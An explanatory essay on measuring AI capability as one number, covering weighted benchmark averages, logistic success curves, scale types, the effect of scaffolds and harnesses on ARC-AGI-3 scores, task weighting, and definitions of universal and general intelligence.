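# Can AI Capability Be Expressed as One Number?

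## What a capability score is

A capability score is a single number for how much an AI model can do. Most such scores describe language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and most start from test results. Somebody gives the model a set of tasks, marks the answers and combines the marks into one number. All of these scores depend on what it means for one model to be more capable than another overall, rather than at a particular task such as translation or fixing software bugs.

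Two models can get the same capability score but be good at different tasks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same top score of 53 on its Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 did better on two of the component tests, AA-Briefcase and SciCode, while Astra did better on two others, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. The shared score is little help in choosing between them for someone whose work resembles only one of those tests.

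People still want a single number. Buyers and journalists want to rank models, including models that nobody has run on the same tests. Researchers want to chart progress over many years, but individual tests don't stay useful long enough, because the best models reach the top of most tests within years or even months (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Researchers also use these charts to make forecasts. Ho and colleagues' paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extends its trend line three years ahead, to October 2028. Anyone who wants to set a threshold above which a model needs extra precautions also needs a scale to set it on. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists certifying a system as safe among the uses of scores, along with deploying a model and ranking one laboratory above another.

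### From answers to a number

Capability here means what an AI system can do at its best, as distinct from what it usually does. A model that could write a working program but gives an incomplete answer still has the capability. Nobody observes capability directly. A test gives a result such as "430 of 500 questions correct", from which the reader infers that the model is "strong at reasoning". Stanford AIMS Lab gives an example of how that inference can fail. Suppose the questions in a coding test come from a popular tutorial site, and the top-scoring models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The scores will be consistent from run to run, but they will measure memory for particular solutions.

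Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, raise the same worry about what testers mean by "capable". Everyone agrees that a program for detecting a rare disease is capable if it finds the disease when it is present and raises few false alarms. A general-purpose model has no such agreed job. A single question in a broad test may require recall, language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which ability improved.

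In a test, an item is one question or task with a rule for marking it. A benchmark is a fixed set of items whose results are combined into a score. A task family is a group of tasks of one kind, such as coding or translation. Stanford AIMS Lab describes every AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and the system's result on that item in each cell.

Models are rarely tested on their own. Software called a scaffold, or harness, supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before they answer, and every run has a computing budget. A configuration is one model with one scaffold, one reasoning setting and one budget. Each row of scores therefore describes a configuration, even where a leaderboard prints only the model's name.

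The columns are items chosen to represent a task distribution, which is the set of tasks that a score covers and the weight each one gets. Sometimes that set is just the benchmark itself, but more often the tester hopes to learn about a larger stock of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, calls the result on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected result on the larger stock "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the larger stock.

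Difficulty is a number that measures how hard a task is, always relative to some reference. A tester can estimate it from how well other models do on the task, how long skilled people take to complete it (the basis of the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR publishes), or ratings of the abilities it requires.

### Four inputs

Most published scores are weighted averages. If a configuration has the chance p₁ of succeeding at the first task, p₂ at the second and so on, and the weights w add up to 1, then

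score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In a plain benchmark of 500 questions, each question has a weight of 1/500. In a composite index, the designers choose the weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their plain average is about 26, the model's published total. A laboratory that cared only about coding and science, in equal parts, would get about 16 from the same results. Both figures are valid, but they weight the kinds of work differently. Artificial Analysis has also changed its own weighting. In version 4.3, a few weeks earlier,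 the categories were partly different and the weights were 30, 20, 30 and 20%.

A score has four inputs: the system configuration, the tasks and their weights, the difficulty of those tasks, and the rule for combining the results. Difficulty has no separate term in the formula because the p's already reflect it. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make it explicit by placing each item on a line from easy to hard and plotting the model's chance of success at every point. The benchmark score is then the average height of that curve at the difficulties of the benchmark's items. If most items are easy, the score mostly reflects performance on easy items, regardless of the benchmark's title.

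The combining rule is easy to overlook because nearly everyone uses the average. Jo and Wilson trace the habit to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account of examinations in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Averaging treats all questions as equally informative. Other theories of testing lead to other rules. One family assumes that a test-taker either has or lacks each of several separate skills. A pupil needs both addition and subtraction to work out 3 + 4 − 1, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of the other. Item response theory uses statistical models to estimate capability and question difficulty together from the results. In its fuller versions, two AI models with the same number of correct answers can receive different capability estimates, because some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

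### The success curve

A success curve plots a system's chance of success against the difficulty of the task. The simplest version in common use, the one-parameter logistic model, needs only the gap between capability and difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and capability and difficulty share one scale. When the two are equal, the chance is exactly one half.

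| Capability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |
| +3 | 95% |

A model's success rate depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model's capability. A model of capability 1 succeeds about 88% of the time on tasks of difficulty −1, where the gap is +2, and about 27% of the time on tasks of difficulty 2, where the gap is −1. It would score 76% on a benchmark with eight of the easy tasks for every two of the hard ones, and 39% if those proportions were reversed.

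If the difficulties of the tasks are known, the same formula also gives capability from success rates. The logarithm of the odds of success equals capability minus difficulty, so a success rate of 88% puts capability 2 above the task's difficulty, and 27% puts it 1 below. The 88% was on a task of difficulty −1 and the 27% on a task of difficulty 2, so both give a capability of 1. The method is appealing because it shows that two percentages that looked contradictory are measurements of the same quantity.

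Chess has used nearly the same equation for decades. In the Elo system, the chance that one player beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the two formulas differ only in scaling. The item corresponds to the opponent, and a correct answer counts as a win for the model. One unit on the scale above equals about 174 Elo points.

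The curve is flat near its ends, so test scores there barely distinguish one model from another. A model of capability 1 has about a 0.03% chance of solving a task of difficulty 9, and a model of capability 3 has about a 0.25% chance, so both will most likely score zero on a hundred such tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, makes the same point about the top of the range, where a very good model and an extremely good one both get full marks.

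The S shape is an assumption, and real tests depart from it in known ways. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% of them right, so the curve should level off at 25% rather than zero. Errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The simplest formula also treats every task as equally good at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, but real tasks vary.

### What kind of scale

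Temperature can illustrate the different kinds of scale. Someone who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them as cold, warm and hot. This ranking is an ordinal scale. It gives only the order, so labelling the bowls 1, 2 and 50 would be as valid as labelling them 1, 2 and 3.

Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences on it represent equal amounts. An increase from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as one from 100 to 120, and this stays true after conversion to Fahrenheit. But the zero is a convention, so water at 2 °C is not twice as hot as water at 1 °C. Saying that one temperature is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Kelvin is a ratio scale, and on it 1 °C is 274.15 and 2 °C is 275.15, an increase of less than half a percent.

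A test percentage is a ratio scale for correct answers, since 20 right answers are twice as many as 10, but it doesn't necessarily measure ability on the same scale. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but hardly anyone would say 50% better. Lewis uses this example to show that a claim about amounts requires much more than a claim about order. A loose connection between test and ability is enough to conclude that one pupil is probably better, but saying how much better requires a connection close to a law of nature.

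The logistic curve does not give the scale a true zero either. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps and predictions unchanged, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on this scale. It is harder to say whether "two units more capable" has a meaning.

### Order, prediction and units

People arguing about capability scores often conflate three questions: whether models can be ranked in a single order, whether one number predicts their results, and whether the units of that number are equal. Answering yes to one does not settle the others.

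Any list of scores can be ranked, so a leaderboard doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on other tasks, which is what matters. The simple success curve predicts that the more capable model has a better chance of success at every difficulty, and that the curves of two models therefore never cross. Results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems grouped into tiers, have not always fit this prediction, so which model is better at mathematics can depend on the tier. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an informal post whose author admits to having no real background in the subject, points to models that solved fewer lower-tier problems than their rivals but more upper-tier ones.

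Prediction requires more than a stable ranking of models. A model's score and a task's difficulty should together give an expected result close to the actual one. Ho and colleagues build their scale on the assumption that one number captures a model's capability. They acknowledge that this "is of course not the case", but they want to see how well the simplest version works. Their prediction errors follow a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than their score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Accurate prediction matters greatly for a safety threshold, because a general score that misjudges a model on the one dangerous family of tasks gives little protection, however well it ranks models overall.

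Even perfect predictions would not settle which units to use for capability. If four successive models have capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a chart of their scores shows steady progress. Replacing each score with e raised to that power gives 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which would appear on a chart as rapidly accelerating progress. If the difficulties are converted the same way, the chance of success becomes capability divided by the sum of capability and difficulty, and every prediction stays the same. Test results alone therefore can't show which chart is right.

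This matters most to anyone who uses a chart to judge whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis answers that the spacing comes from the curve Epoch AI chose to assume, so the equal steps are part of that assumption rather than a finding about the models.

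## Which system gets the score: the model alone or the model with its scaffold

Changing only the scaffold can move a model's score by dozens of points on tasks that require action. Anyone who wants one number for a model's capability therefore has to decide how much of the surrounding software the number should cover.

### What a scaffold adds

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. That is enough for an exam question, because a marker can compare the text with the right answer. In a computer game, if the model writes "move left", nothing moves until another program reads the words, presses the key and sends back the new state of the board. Without that program, the model should have no score on the game rather than a zero, because it never made an attempt.

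The ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize, include scores for models alone and for models with scaffolds. In the first two versions, the model receives a puzzle and returns a grid of coloured cells, with no tools. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the goal as well as reach it.

The scaffold starts with a prompt. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the ARC-AGI-3 prompt gives the model a text version of each frame and the current level, but no information about how the run will be scored.

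If the tester allows tools, the score can reflect them as well as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in an outside harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a maze solver, added combat rules, modelled the moving patrols and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. The people who had tried the same games had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

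The scaffold also manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless the scaffold sends it again, and the context has a maximum length. When a long game exceeds that length, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a method called compaction. It can also keep or discard the private reasoning the model wrote before each move.

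Finally, the scaffold may allow several attempts. A system with a 30% chance on each of five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But this gain depends on recognising the successful attempt, because choosing one of the five at random brings the chance back to 30%. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng et al., 2026) leaves this choice to the system under test. Each of its 48 tasks is to write code that beats a research paper's published code. During a five-hour run, the system can submit any number of versions and see a provisional score for each, but it must choose the final one itself.

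### Four candidates for the score

The simplest option is to score every model in one fixed reference scaffold. Comparing the scores shows which model does more with the same interface. That suits public leaderboards and people who track progress from one model to the next.

Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous needs to know what a determined user could get it to do. The relevant system is then the model in the most effective known scaffold, at a stated budget. The budget is part of the system's definition because extra attempts and longer runs can raise the score without any change to the model.

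Buyers care about the product as shipped, including its scaffold and restrictions. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models test them this way, using the settings it deploys in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The restrictions can lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. In Mang and colleagues' results, Google refused to continue two runs of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and both count as failures. A buyer would also count them as failures, but a refusal is poor evidence that the model could not have done the task.

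A model's average score across scaffolds would tell a developer who has not yet chosen a scaffold how well the model tends to do. Calculating it requires a list of scaffolds and a weight for each, and there is no obvious list. Pooling published results does not produce this average. The outside results that Ho and colleagues use generally come from different scaffolds for different models, so each model is scored with whichever scaffold its testers chose.

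### When the scaffold changes the order

Suppose several models each run in several scaffolds. Each result then splits into three parts:

score = model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average score across the scaffolds. The scaffold effect is how much a scaffold raises or lowers scores on average. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular scaffold than expected from the other two effects.

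If the interaction is always zero, the choice of scaffold hardly matters for comparing models. The scaffold effect is the same for both models and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so a model that leads by ten points in one scaffold leads by ten in all of them. Small interactions change the gaps but leave the order alone. The order changes when the interaction outweighs the difference between the model effects, as in this invented example:

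| | Common scaffold | Maker's own scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 85 | 67.5 |

Scores in the common scaffold average 11.25 points below the overall average, and scores in the makers' scaffolds average 11.25 points above it. Model A averages 65, so its predicted score in the common scaffold is 65 − 11.25 = 53.75. Its actual score is 60, so the interaction is +6.25. Model B's predicted score there is 56.25 and its actual score is 50, so the interaction is −6.25. In the makers' scaffolds, the interaction is −6.25 for model A and +6.25 for model B.

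Model A wins by 10 points when both models use the same scaffold, and Model B wins by 15 when each uses its best one. B leads slightly on average if the two results have equal weight, but A leads if the same-scaffold result has more than 60% of the weight. So we can't say which model is more capable here without specifying the scaffold.

In the second column, A and B each run in their own scaffold, so B's lead there may be due to better engineering around the model. Running A in B's scaffold would help separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, but the result could be hard to interpret if B's makers designed the scaffold around features that A lacks.

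### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI examined the runs and found two problems in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the 25 public games with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. On those games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

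The benchmark's scoring rule probably enlarges such effects. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the number of human actions divided by the number of AI actions, squared and capped at 100%. A model that forgets what it learned and solves a level in twice as many actions as the human scores only 25%.

By September ARC Prize had two official harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's maker, which in Astra's case means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest $100):

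| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

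Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than its best result in the Standard harness.

Effort and harness also seem to interact strongly. Effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about 3 in the Provider Adapter. Much of this may be because scores near 100% have no room to differ. On the log-odds scale, which the success curve uses, the gap between "max" and "none" is about 1.1 units in the Standard harness and 0.9 in the Provider Adapter, though the conversion is rough because these are efficiency scores rather than success rates. The order of "none" and "low" also changes between the harnesses, which no conversion of this kind can remove. "None"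 scores almost 18 points higher than "low" in the Standard harness and 1.3 points lower in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize publishes single runs without averaging, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

ARC Prize says the two results measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare providers under equal conditions, and it expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter result shows how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. That fits OpenAI's July argument that tests should match the settings it uses in its products.

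Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch story did too. Those figures come from different harnesses. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol on the Standard harness, and switching to the Provider Adapter added the other 37 points of the gap. ARC Prize's *Results* makes the same mistake easy by listing 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column.

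The others quickly caught up in the same column. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100.00%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 got its 100% with a provider adapter. Scores this close to 100% are a poor way to rank the three models. Astra was still 37 points short of 100% with the Standard harness, so that harness may be the more useful of the two for telling strong models apart.

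### One capability value per agent

The same problem arises when researchers estimate capability statistically. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) collects results from 17 benchmarks of tasks that require action. It defines an agent as a model with its scaffold, and its data cover 497 agents built from 216 models and 90 scaffolds. It uses the logistic success curve to estimate one capability value for each agent.

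That value contains all three terms of the sum above. If a model appears in only one scaffold and that scaffold runs no other model, the value cannot be divided between them, because adding 5 to the model effect and subtracting 5 from the scaffold effect leaves every prediction the same. Krsteski and Meyer say that the capability value may include the effectiveness of the scaffold and its tools. Their fitted values describe the data well. Given a randomly chosen successful attempt and a randomly chosen failed one, they assign the higher score to the successful one about 94% of the time. This fit shows that the values work for the agents, but not how much the models contributed.

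A statistician could estimate separate effects for models and scaffolds if many of the same models ran in many of the same scaffolds. But 216 models and 90 scaffolds have 19,440 possible pairings, and the 497 agents cover less than 3% of them.

The FrontierCS Capabilities Index, which Mang and colleagues fit to the results of their 48 tasks, has no such overlap because they ran each of the 12 models in only one harness. For each run, the index uses which of the task's measures the agent's code beat the published code on, and how far its overall score was above or below the published code's. Ten points on the index equal one unit of log-odds, and Kimi K2.7 in its own harness is set to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code came first, passing 58% of its runs, while every other agent passed fewer than half.

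Mang and colleagues name the agents after their models but state that the harness is part of what they measure. The index is a fair guide for choosing among those 12 combinations of model and harness, but it can't show whether Opus 5.5 would still lead if all 12 models ran in Claude Code.

### Score against cost

Even with a fixed scaffold, the score can still depend on how much the tester spends. Reasoning for longer, playing more moves and making more attempts all cost money. A single published score is therefore one point on a curve of score against cost. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's ARC-AGI-3 score only at "high" effort (30.16%), because the testing window was short.

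Mang and colleagues calculate such a curve for every agent. For a given spending limit, they keep the results of runs that finished within it and treat the rest as having submitted nothing. Holding task difficulties fixed, they find the index value that best fits these outcomes, then repeat this for other limits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads at the smallest budgets, although its lead depends on how they price its tokens, and Opus 5.5 leads at the largest.

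Unless one agent's curve is higher at every budget, which agent is more capable depends on how much the user will spend.

The effort setting is a poor guide to what a run actually costs. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, lines join one model's results at different reasoning levels, and they typically flatten as reasoning gets longer. Better scores usually cost more, but in the Standard harness, Astra's "max" effort setting had the highest score and the lowest cost, while "none" cost the most. This is probably because more reasoning about each move leads to fewer wasted moves. Runs can also exceed spending limits. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in the table cost more than that.

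### Fixed scaffold or best scaffold

The main argument for a fixed scaffold is that it keeps other people's work out of the model's score. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize bars custom harnesses because its benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. It also reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% was real, but most of the credit belonged to the designers, who already understood the game.

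Testing every model with the same scaffold can still be unfair, though. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation and may lower their scores more than those of another maker's models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the July dispute was about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Claude's interface already offered.

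The argument for scoring a model with its best scaffold is that a weaker one underestimates what the model can do. The two settings that nearly tripled Sol's score were already available to OpenAI's customers. In late July, when Opus 5 held the official record at about 30%, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with 100% on the public games at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can hand part of the work to a builder that writes an executable model of the game and tests it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold. Both results are self-reported, and Strands Agents is promoting its software, so they are weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own runs, but they point in the same direction as the official Astra results.

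Scoring a model with its best known scaffold also has a weakness, because the result depends on how hard people have looked for a good one. A model that thousands of developers have worked with will probably have a better scaffold than an equally capable model released last week. The best score so far is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the bound is tighter for some models than for others.

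François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, proposed a compromise after OpenAI's July results. The Decoder reports that he would exclude harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that any customer can use. He accepted that providers would then run under somewhat different conditions, provided that the settings and costs are published. His rule would exclude the harness in the Duke example, which was made for one game. How it would treat a general product that happens to suit the test is less clear. The boundary between model and scaffold also moves over time. For example, asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models.

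A fixed scaffold is still better for ranking models, as long as nobody treats its score as the limit of what a model can do. For a safety threshold, underestimating a model is more serious than overestimating it. A scaffold that hides an ability can lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model without precautions, whereas one that adds human help may lead it to take unnecessary precautions. If the ARC-AGI-3 games had tested a dangerous skill with a threshold at 70%, a laboratory using only the Standard harness would have cleared Astra, and its customers could have pushed the model past the threshold by switching on two settings.

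## How the choice of tasks decides which model scores higher

Even with the scaffold and the budget fixed, someone still has to decide which tasks to test and how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in translation, while model B scores 65 and 80. If coding gets a weight of w and translation gets the rest, then

A's score = 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w

B's score = 65w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 15w

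A scores higher when 60 + 20w is greater than 80 − 15w, which means that w, the weight on coding, must be more than 4/7 (about 57%). With equal weights, B scores 72.5 and A scores 70, but with 70% of the weight on coding, A scores 74 and B scores 69.5.

Testers often set such weights without meaning to. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, a test with 60 coding questions and 40 translation questions puts A ahead by a point, and a test with 50 of each puts B ahead.

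### When the weights don't matter

Some pairs of models keep their order whatever the weights. A leads or ties under every weighting exactly when A does at least as well as B on every task. The proof takes one subtraction. If a₁, a₂ and so on are A's results and b₁, b₂ and so on are B's, then

A's score − B's score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Weights are never negative, so if model A does at least as well as model B on every task, A leads or ties under any weighting. If B does better on even one task, B leads when that task gets all the weight, and still leads when the other tasks each get a small enough share.

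Decision theorists call this relation dominance. It depends only on which model scores higher on each task, so rescaling a test doesn't affect it as long as the models stay in the same order. Dominance becomes rarer as tasks are added, because B might score higher on any new task. Fable 5.1 and Astra tied on the Intelligence Index, and neither dominates the other, because each scored higher on some of the component tests.

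When neither model dominates, the weights decide. People have therefore looked for a set of weights that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Averaging over every possible problem

Giving every possible problem the same weight looks like the fairest option, but it makes all scores equal.

Suppose a fixed rule has to guess the third digit in a row of zeros and ones from the first two. The eight possible rows form four pairs that differ only in the third digit, such as 000 and 001. The rule makes the same guess for both rows in a pair, so it is right about exactly one of them. Every fixed rule therefore gets four out of eight, whether it is "repeat the second digit" or "always guess zero".

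The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this result. Hernández-Orallo explains in *I.G* (2018) that if every combination of inputs and outputs is equally likely, no learning method beats any other on average. He takes the fact that animals and computers learn as evidence that real-world problems aren't distributed this way. Physical laws and other living things produce patterns, whereas most problems in a uniform average have none. A useful weighting therefore has to assume that some patterns are more common than others.

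### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made such an assumption in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where simple problems get more weight than complicated ones. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. Each μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could run and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one millionth.

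Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment. The definition is still attractive because it includes every computable task and weights each one by its simplicity, so no committee has to choose the weights.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's definition needs a reference machine, an idealised computer for measuring the lengths. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity, but Hernández-Orallo notes that a fixed difference in length becomes an exponential difference in weight here, because K is in the exponent. A change of 100 bits can multiply a weight by about 10³⁰.

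In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter show that any computable agent, however foolish, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. The environment they need gives full reward as long as an agent does exactly what the foolish agent would do, and none from the first deviation onwards. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has such a short program that it takes nearly all the weight in the score. Leike and Hutter also show that an agent that is optimal on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

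Dominance can't rank agents either. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. Universal intelligence is precisely defined once someone chooses a reference machine, but that choice determines how much weight each environment gets. Hernández-Orallo prefers to spread the weight evenly over levels of difficulty, which requires a way to measure difficulty.

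### Efficiency of learning

François Chollet objected to scoring skill at all in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new task differs from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after ten million games and the other after a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this definition.

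Measuring learning efficiency improves on measuring test scores because it separates learning from memorised solutions, but the tasks still have to be weighted. Chollet's formula averages over a "scope" of tasks and gives each task a value, which he describes as subjective. He argues for a scope modelled on what humans can learn. If model A learns new programming languages from fewer examples than model B, and B learns human languages from fewer examples than A, which one scores higher overall depends on the weights, as it did with test scores.

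### Weights from the economy

A tester could also weight tasks by how many people do them or by the total pay those people earn, and the two methods can give opposite rankings. Suppose an economy has one million programmers earning $120,000 a year and two million translators earning $40,000. Coding gets a third of the weight if the tester counts workers, so B leads 75 to about 67. If the tester uses total pay instead, coding's weight rises to 60% and A leads 72 to 71.

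The technology being scored can also change the economic weights. If cheap machine translation halved translators' pay, coding's share of the total would rise from 60% to 75%. Model A's lead would grow from 1 point to more than 6, even though neither model had improved.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. They leave economic measurement to other researchers and take their list of abilities from psychology.

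### Ten domains of human ability

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. To list those abilities they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on human test results. They adapt it into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and describe the tasks in each one. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

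| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no reweighting of the domains can put GPT-4 ahead, but it can change the size of GPT-5's lead. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) offers a different set of weights for the same domains, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed, as one defensible choice among several. With those weights, GPT-5 scores about 64 and GPT-4 about 30, which widens the gap from 30 points to 34. Putting all the weight on reasoning would widen it to 70, and putting it all on long-term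 memory storage would close it.

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the human theory constrains testers by fixing the domains in advance, so they cannot drop the ones where a favoured system does badly. The paper says testers still have discretion over how to adapt the tests and set the weights, and should disclose those choices. Even the number of domains is open to choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and keeps five, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1.

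The theory gives no reason to prefer equal weights. Psychologists identified these domains by finding which test results correlate across people. Those correlations don't show how much each domain matters, or that AI models vary in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable.

### Generality in place of intelligence

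The trouble may come from trying to measure intelligence at all. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that testers should instead measure generality, meaning how well and how reliably a model performs across many tasks.

Dhar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence. Generality is the aim of building systems that do many things well. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks will keep representing intelligence. Realism is the belief that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its results. Dhar and colleagues argue that testers need only generality. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first treats handball and badminton as the tasks that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The second looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence"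 but finds no single quality that suits all three sports. The third aims for good average performance across the three and succeeds without assuming stability or realism. They stipulate these outcomes, so the story illustrates their argument more than it supports it.

Models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is evidence against using puzzle scores to judge how useful a model is. It is weaker evidence against the existence of a real general ability, because the puzzles could be a poor measure of it.

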